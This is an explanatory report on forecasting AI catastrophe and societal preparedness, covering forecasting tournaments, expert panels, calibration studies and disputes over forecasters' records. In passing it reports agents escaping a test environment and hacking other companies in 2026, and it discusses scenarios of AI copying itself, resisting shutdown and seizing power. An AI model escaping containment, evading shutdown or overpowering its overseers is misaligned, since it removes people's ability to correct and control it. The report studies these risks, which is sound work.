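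Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. A group's median is therefore safer to use than the forecast of one impressive individual, although it can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes, as happened with AI.

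The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-run risk, so the results give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The mistake about AI's speed still matters for preparedness, because if AI arrives sooner than people expect, institutions have less time to get ready, whichever group is right about how dangerous it will be.

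### What sceptics and worried experts disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism movement had recommended. (Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them work on AI risk.)

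The project lasted eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

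Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with their change of mind. Three people is a tiny sample, but this is unusually direct evidence that views about preparedness affect forecasts of catastrophe.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four questions behind much of the disagreement:

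1. How long will it take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters?
2. How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
3. Would an advanced AI still find it hard to kill everyone?
4. How adequately will society respond to the danger?

Only the last of these is directly about preparedness. A sceptic could expect governments to respond badly and still give a low probability because killing everyone is hard, so the 0.12% doesn't show that sceptics are confident in governments.

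The sceptics and the concerned participants both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The two groups were closer on long-term risk. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

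In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two sides argued from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. In the discussion under the post, one reader noticed that the concerned group's own summary began by saying that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the group's position. Soares made this point about survival against Carlsmith, and someone who misses it may think that only the pessimists need a long chain of assumptions.

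Another reader argued that an argument that can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting records probably isn't good enough to justify a high probability. That is a fair warning to the concerned group. But those records come mostly from short-run questions about politics and economics, and superforecasters as a group had given the olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

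Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make sceptics more worried, while years of AI progress without one would make the concerned group less worried.

Even so, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An expected change can be small because the surprising answer is unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, still far below the concerned group's, and the reassuring answer would lower it to 0.4%.

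In 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked other companies, which is the kind of real-world evidence the sceptics wanted. It doesn't settle this question, because agents could do both without being able to survive independently and resist shutdown.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees. The panel is much larger and broader than the tournament's group of AI experts.

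The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 saw about a one in three chance that AI will be at least as important as the industrial revolution by 2040, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. The experts rated AI's likely impact on a ten-level scale. On average, they gave a 24% chance to Level 9, a "technology of the millennium" like the industrial revolution, and 11% to Level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answer, and both groups had raised their estimates since 2025.

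Experts may still be underestimating how fast AI improves. In the same survey, they predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts forecast the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave forecasts for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

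| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the difference was that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This is the panel's clearest statement about preparedness. But the fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't measure the value of extra time, because AI in the rapid scenario is also far more capable. To separate the effects of time and capability, the institute would need forecasts for equally capable AI arriving at different dates.

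Some panellists expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. The panel's other forecasts make this plausible. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 31% chance of a serious warning by 2035. An event of that size would be much smaller than the disaster Carlsmith imagined, and Soares doubted that even a large disaster would come before it was too late.

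Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the June export-control action, but it said it would watch what happened with GPT-5.6. A forecast made now should probably be higher than 50%, because the US government has since shown it is willing to step in. The question is a narrow measure of preparedness, because some dangers arise before a release.

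Some panellists thought government restrictions were unlikely because companies' own restraint would make them unnecessary. They would see a lack of restrictions as a good sign, but others would see it as a sign that governments were unprepared. This makes it hard to infer preparedness from a single policy.

The panel's median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Some thought AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. The panel expected reported American losses from cybercrime to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Many of those who expected high losses thought defenders would struggle because they rely on old systems and people are easy to fool. The panel was forecasting harm, but its reasons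 were partly about weak institutions and defences.

The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered AI's potential benefits. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, many panellists doubted that new treatments alone would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high.

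### Two views among AI researchers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to look for the beliefs behind such differences.

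Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly.

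That question comes closest of any in Field's survey to measuring preparedness. But it combines a technical question with the ones Mengesha and colleagues asked about who would notice the problem and who could order a shutdown.

The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

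The evidence for this is weak. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about technology and sometimes an ordinary news story about AI, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a mild test, but one would expect some effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause.

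About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 5% can think estimates of 50% are overstated and still want researchers to work on the risk.

### How the method affects the answer

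The format of a question can greatly change people's answers. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the tournament's researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. On the log-odds scale, that is a shift of about 14, compared with a distance of 9.2 between 1% and 99%.

A reader pointed this out in a comment on the institute's announcement and wondered whether experts who say 2% might have said 1 in 50,000 if asked for odds. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who had mostly formed their views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion could point to a test of it. The choice between percentages and odds should affect forecasts of preparedness less, because people find percentages between 10% and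 90% fairly natural, but it still matters for anyone who wants to say 1% or 99%.

Researchers can also misreport what they asked. In the panel's first survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario came closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute agreed and corrected its report.

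Forecasts also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams reports that the organisers recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than most people in their fields. The panel's figures are consistent with this. Its broader group of experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 even if progress was rapid, while the tournament's AI experts gave 12% without that assumption. But the two surveys were four years apart, so selection may not fully explain the difference.

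Field's survey could be biased in either direction. Field emailed 1,090 people, but only about 10% replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme as Field.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, was meant to help identify the better long-range forecasters. In the tournament, people who scored well on it gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. The lower estimates would deserve more weight if people who predict others' forecasts well were also more accurate about the distant future.

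There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting one another, but they were no better at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Knowing one another's views helps them score well on this measure but is little evidence about AI.

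### Asking about preparedness directly

Williams suggests that future tournaments ask for forecasts of risk under particular policies. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if inspectors can halt a dangerous training run, and again if they can't. The difference would show how much forecasters think that power would help. They could also estimate the chance that inspectors will have the power by 2030, which would be a forecast about one part of preparedness that people could check within a few years.

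Williams also proposes more short-run questions about things that policy can change, such as the share of synthetic DNA companies that screen their customers and orders. Such questions could cover the capabilities Mengesha and colleagues listed. They would give forecasters a track record on preparedness itself, which neither the tournament nor the panel has yet provided.

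## How often confident forecasters have been right

The closest substitute for a track record of forecasts about preparedness is how often people have been right when they were almost certain about other things. Psychologists have been collecting data on this for about 50 years.

### Certainty in the laboratory

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* discusses 1977 experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein on how often people are right when they feel virtually certain. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that they were right. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the question format.

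Percentages leave little room near the top of the scale, so the researchers also asked for odds. Participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were wrong about 27% of the time instead of the expected 1%. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, at least one answer in ten was wrong. A 73% success rate corresponds to log odds of 1.0, compared with 4.6 for odds of 100 to 1, so people had less than a quarter of the evidence their odds implied.

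The researchers suspected that some people didn't understand odds, so they gave another group a lecture on the subject first. This group was still far too confident. Most participants were also willing to bet money on their odds, which suggests that they meant them.

Feedback helped more than instruction. In a later study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people sets of 200 questions and, after each set, showed them how well calibrated they had been. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. But the skill carried over only modestly to some related tasks, and not at all to others. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence in their own fields. People who forecast society's readiness for AI get almost no feedback of this kind.

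People are most overconfident on hard questions and often slightly underconfident on very easy ones. Some psychologists attribute part of the overconfidence to experimenters, who may have picked too many questions with surprising answers. Whether society will be ready for AI is a hard question, so someone who answers it alone is more likely to be too confident than too cautious.

### When caution is the mistake

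People also avoid extreme probabilities when they should use them. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews evidence that people overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of very likely ones. Avital Morris, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it.

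Averages of many forecasts are more likely to be too cautious. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecast can be too high by only one percentage point but too low by much more, so errors pull the average towards 50%. They affect the median much less, because it depends only on how many forecasts are above and below it.

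The other reason is that each person knows they are missing information. Tetlock gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. Three advisers each tell a president there is a 70% chance of something, but one relies on satellite images, another on informants and another on broken codes. The president should be more than 70% confident. If all three advisers started at 50% and their evidence is independent, each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, and together they justify about 93%. If all three had read the same report, the president should still be only 70% confident.

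To correct for both effects, forecasters can "extremize" a pooled probability p, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1 with the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This multiplies the log odds by a. Baron and colleagues tested it on 80 questions from the first year of a tournament on world events with nearly 2,000 participants. They found the value of a that gave the best Brier score for each group. "Experts" here are people who rated their own knowledge of a question relatively highly.

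| Forecasts combined | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after | What 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 82% |
| Others, average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 93% |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 88% |

Experts' forecasts needed less correction, presumably because experts were missing less information. The improvement is somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose *a*, which sets the strength of the correction, after they knew the answers. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that the method gives analysts another number to choose. In other data, Baron and colleagues found that the best value of *a* was below 1, which makes forecasts less extreme, because the original forecasts had been too extreme.

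Han and Budescu show how much the best correction can vary from one forecast to another. Two economists in the European Central Bank's survey forecast the same inflation figure. The best correction for one made the forecast less extreme, while the best correction for the other raised a 70% probability to 99%. But each correction was fitted to a single known result, so no one could have worked it out in advance.

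The formula also assumes that 50% is the neutral starting point, which can be badly wrong for rare events. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. With a = 2.5, the formula turns this into 0.7%. But suppose that anyone without special information should start at 1%, so that 12% is a large move upwards. Pushing the forecast the same proportion further from that starting point gives 87%. The experts' answer could therefore become either a very low probability of catastrophe or a high one, depending on the starting point.

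Forecasts of preparedness have less of this problem, because the base rates of unpreparedness in past cases were between 40% and 75%. But people who forecast AI policy read many of the same reports and often talk to one another. If their median chance of unpreparedness is 80%, extremizing it with a = 2.5 would raise it to 97%, and most of that increase would be unjustified unless they had reached 80% from different evidence.

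### Political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of expert forecasts about politics. Starting in the 1980s, he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. Events they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and their "sure things" failed to happen about 27% of the time. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

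Tetlock's study of expert forecasts is famous for comparing experts to chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, point out that experts did about as well as random guessing on many questions but not all. Experts did best on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. Transformative AI may well be further away than that.

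Experts who were wrong often defended themselves by saying that what they predicted had almost happened. This defense is sometimes reasonable, but a forecaster who counts every near miss as a success won't notice if their 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time.

The experts who sounded most certain were, on average, worse forecasters than those who gave reasons on both sides. Tetlock thinks television producers prefer the more confident experts. If he is right, the experts the public hears most often are a poor sample of expert opinion on both AI and elections.

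### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock also asked some of his experts for longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares the forecasts with what happened. It counts a forecast as right if it was above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it didn't.

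| Forecasters | Right overall | Wrong when above 50% | Wrong when below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 96% | 23% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 94% | 45% | 4% |
| Borders, specialists | 90% | 24% | 9% |
| Borders, others | 89% | 27% | 10% |

The specialists on nuclear weapons were skilled at long-range forecasting. When they predicted that a country would get the bomb, they were right more often than the other forecasters, so they weren't just exaggerating a danger in their own field. But specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasts about borders, so knowing a subject well evidently isn't enough to predict it.

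The high scores are less impressive than they look, because the events being forecast were rare. Someone who always said that a country wouldn't get nuclear weapons would have been right 92% of the time on the questions the nuclear specialists answered. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The samples were small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

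The results can't show whether 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time, because people could choose only multiples of 10%. Anyone who thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10% had to choose zero, and 65% of answers were zero.

People also underestimated how quickly risks add up. An event with a steady 10% chance of happening in any five-year period has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years, but most people who gave such a risk 10% or more for the first five years raised it too little for the later periods. Forecasters of AI preparedness could likewise underestimate the chance that a serious accident will eventually happen, or that Congress will eventually pass a strong law.

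A claim that society will be unprepared partly assumes that institutions won't gain the capabilities they lack. Forecasts of no change are usually safe over a year or two. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short run and too little in the long run. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2045 therefore has much less reason to be sure that governments will still be unready than one who expects it in 2028.

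The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years. On average, the specialists gave this a 5% chance and the others gave it 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. People who reassure the public about a rare disaster will have excellent records until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists' average log score would have been 3.21, against 2.63 for the others (lower is better).

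### What forecasting sites can show about claims above 95%

Superforecasters can make finer distinctions than Tetlock's experts. Econlib (2015) quotes a test in which rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest five percentage points made them less accurate, while rounding ordinary forecasters' to the nearest 20 points reduced accuracy only a little. The difference between 90% and 95% is therefore meaningful when a superforecaster is answering a short-run question.

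It is much less clear that the difference between 95% and 99% is meaningful. The intelligence agency that ran the tournament picked questions about events that its experts gave between a 10% and a 90% chance. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect superforecasting methods to help less as events become rarer. They add that neither they nor their critics know where the methods stop helping.

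Public forecasting sites have many more questions, and some publish charts comparing stated probabilities with results. These charts can test forecasts above 95% as a group, because a few hundred forecasts are enough to tell 95% from 99%. But people can usually revise their forecasts until a question closes. In late December, for example, someone might give a 98% chance of no war by New Year's Eve mostly because so few days remain. Such forecasts can make a site's record above 95% look excellent without showing that anyone could have been that confident ten years in advance.

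The sites also limit the probabilities people can enter. For years Metaculus, one of the largest, accepted nothing below 1% or above 99%. This was a sensible way to keep one careless answer from ruining someone's score, but records from those years can't show whether anyone should be trusted when they are 99.9% confident.

### Confident claims about dangerous technology

In December 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a "certainty" that, if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. This didn't happen. Snow had assumed that there would be no agreement on testing and that China and several other countries would soon have bombs. Governments signed the partial test ban in 1963, and by 1966 China was the only new nuclear power, so he could have said that his conditions weren't met. But American and Soviet arsenals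 kept growing, and he had no good reason to be certain. Even a yearly risk of 3.7%, the upper bound from 81 years without nuclear use, gives only a 31% chance over ten years.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich was just as confident about famine. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that it was too late to prevent hundreds of millions of people from starving within a decade. According to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness Of Experts* (2019), his reasoning was simple arithmetic, since the population was growing exponentially and the food supply wasn't. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than he had predicted. Farmers had adopted new kinds of wheat and rice that produced much larger harvests, and birth rates fell.

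Snow and Ehrlich both underestimated how much people would respond to the danger, or how lucky people would be. Their mistakes are a reason to doubt forecasts that AI is certain to cause a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to doubt confident forecasts that society will be unprepared, because the world avoided nuclear war in the 1960s without being well prepared to do so.

They may also have exaggerated to be heard. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give illustrative figures for the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. A superforecaster who wanted to catch 99% of real dangers would have to raise the alarm in 90% of the cases where there was no danger. Someone who thinks one missed disaster is much worse than many false alarms may reasonably accept this. Their warnings are a reason to investigate, but not a good guide to how probable the danger is.

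Reassuring forecasts have failed just as badly. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers said about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the engineers had been right, and about one in a million if the managers had been. Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights, for which NASA later estimated the risk at about 1 in 10.

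The managers' figure was a forecast about their own organisation's preparations, so it is the closest of these cases to a claim that an AI company has its models under control. The engineers knew more about the hardware and had less reason to defend the programme. A forecaster should look for similar disagreements inside AI companies. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly consider some models unsafe to release.

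Some extremely confident reassurances have been correct. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible. A fuller report by Teller and two others, finished in 1946, found that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. By then the first bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere. We can't tell from one success whether the risk was closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, but the physicists had a calculation with a margin of safety, which neither Snow nor NASA's managers had.

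The same laboratory got another calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Scientists expected about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would play almost no part in the reaction, but it supplied extra fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died.

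These two results don't mean that such calculations are wrong half the time. The Castle Bravo forecast depended on an estimate of the explosion's size, while the atmosphere could have ignited only if the estimates had all been wrong in the same direction and by more than a wide safety margin. But the scientists in 1954 were experienced and had strong reasons to be careful, and they still missed an important reaction.

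Experts have also been too sure that dangerous inventions wouldn't arrive. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon after reading about Rutherford's remark. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, which he put at about 10% when a colleague asked what he meant. Less than four years later he had produced one. Scott Alexander, on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, cites a rule by the writer Arthur C. Clarke that a distinguished elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong.

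### Famous failures are a biased sample

Nobody tested Clarke's rule by listing everything distinguished scientists have called impossible and counting how often they were wrong. Rutherford's remark is famous because he was wrong, while hardly anyone remembers the physicists who correctly said that a particular perpetual motion machine wouldn't work.

Suppose experts make 1,000 claims with 99% confidence and are perfectly calibrated, so 990 of the claims are right and 10 are wrong. If people remember half the failures but only 1% of the successes, they will remember five failures and about ten successes. They will then think that claims made with 99% confidence are wrong a third of the time.

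Apart from the atmosphere calculation, which was clearly right, the claims above are well known mainly because they failed. They show that intelligent, well-informed people can be certain and wrong, about safety as well as danger, but not how often this happens. Tetlock's study is much better evidence of that, because he recorded the predictions before anyone knew the answers.

A single public bet can mislead in the same way. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. They fell, and many people concluded that Ehrlich had been wrong about population. Economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found Ehrlich would have won in 63% of them. But this doesn't support his view, because metal prices are very weak evidence about the effects of population growth.

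### The records of people in the AI debate

The best-known argument over a forecaster's record in AI is about Yudkowsky, who wrote in April 2022 that humanity was virtually certain not to survive AI. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought people were giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, and started the argument that June by publishing a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

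As a young man around 1999, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, would probably cause human extinction within about a decade. He founded an organisation to prevent this by building a superintelligence first, which he expected a small team to do in a few years. Later he was very confident that AI would go from fairly weak to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. Garfinkel thought that the arguments for this in the 2000s had serious gaps, and that some people who had accepted them changed their minds when others pointed out the gaps. He concluded that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident in dramatic predictions, and that his estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established AI safety researchers.

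The nanotechnology example is the most striking because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's current prediction, but it is also the oldest. Yudkowsky has long asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and some readers thought that using the example against him was like judging someone by a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that most students don't devote years of their lives to the conclusion of a bad essay. That is a good reason to think Yudkowsky took the prediction seriously, but it doesn't show that he would reason the same way 20 years later.

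Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start. He later said he should have explained that they were the ones that came to mind after he had already formed a low opinion of Yudkowsky's record. He also said he would drop or rewrite an example about the goals of advanced AI, and he accepted that his overall conclusion needed more support. His examples have the same sampling problem as those of Rutherford and Snow. A fair test would need a list of all Yudkowsky's predictions with a probability for each, but he never gave probabilities for most of them.

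One critic of the post argued that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, while those who say little of interest make no claims that could prove wrong. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but thought the main reason to listen to him is to learn which ideas to take seriously, not to copy his probabilities. Garfinkel answered that nearly everyone in the discussion already took AI risk seriously. They still needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%, and originality doesn't help much with that.

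Garfinkel has the stronger argument in this exchange, specifically about probabilities. Yudkowsky noticed AI risk long before most people did, which is good evidence that his arguments deserve attention but weak evidence that his 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time. This is because people can also be early when they are too confident before the evidence is in.

Yudkowsky did better in a direct comparison with Christiano, who expects AI to improve more gradually. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was also well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

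The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. Someone who had trusted them equally about the speed of AI progress should now lean towards Yudkowsky by about 67% to 33%. But both had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in the competition. Neither company's system solved it in 2025.

Events in 2026 have so far also mostly fitted Christiano's prediction that society would get warnings and a chance to practise. But he and Yudkowsky disagree most about what happens after AI becomes far more capable than people, and no bet between them has settled any of that yet.

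## When a very high or very low probability is justified

A very high or very low probability is justified when the evidence is strong enough to move someone that far from a sensible starting estimate, even after they allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. A forecast that society will be unprepared needs different evidence from a forecast of catastrophe, so it matters which one a probability refers to.

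### What the extreme numbers refer to

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the book's thesis, that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The thesis leaves open whether anyone will build it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the conditional claim an easy call, but in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they decline to make "hard calls", such as when the dangerous kind of AI will arrive. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares used milder words, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence, which could mean a probability of 60% or 99%.

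A *New York Times* reporter, in a profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. Taken literally, this leaves at most 0.5% for all futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, which seems at odds with a book calling for a worldwide ban. He may have meant the chance if AI development continues on its present course.

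Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, which Field cites, is for an existential catastrophe. He has long argued that controlling a superintelligence may be impossible. At the other end, JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) puts Yann LeCun's estimate below 0.01%, and also describes it as less likely than an asteroid. The asteroid comparison implies a limit about 100 times lower, since Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. Both descriptions of LeCun's view are secondhand, so it's unclear how literally he would want them taken.

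The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog showed his working. Max Harms of MIRI, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, lists his five stages. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AI that could seize power. If someone does, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training keeps it safe, and if that fails, a 70% chance that better methods work. If those fail too, he gives a 60% chance that people catch a dangerous system and shut AI down in time, and finally a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these saves us is

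0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

That estimate covers only misaligned AI. He gives about an 8% chance that AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse.

| Who | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | None | Everyone's death, if someone builds superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky, according to a reporter | 99.5% | Death from AI, with no stated condition |
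| Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe |
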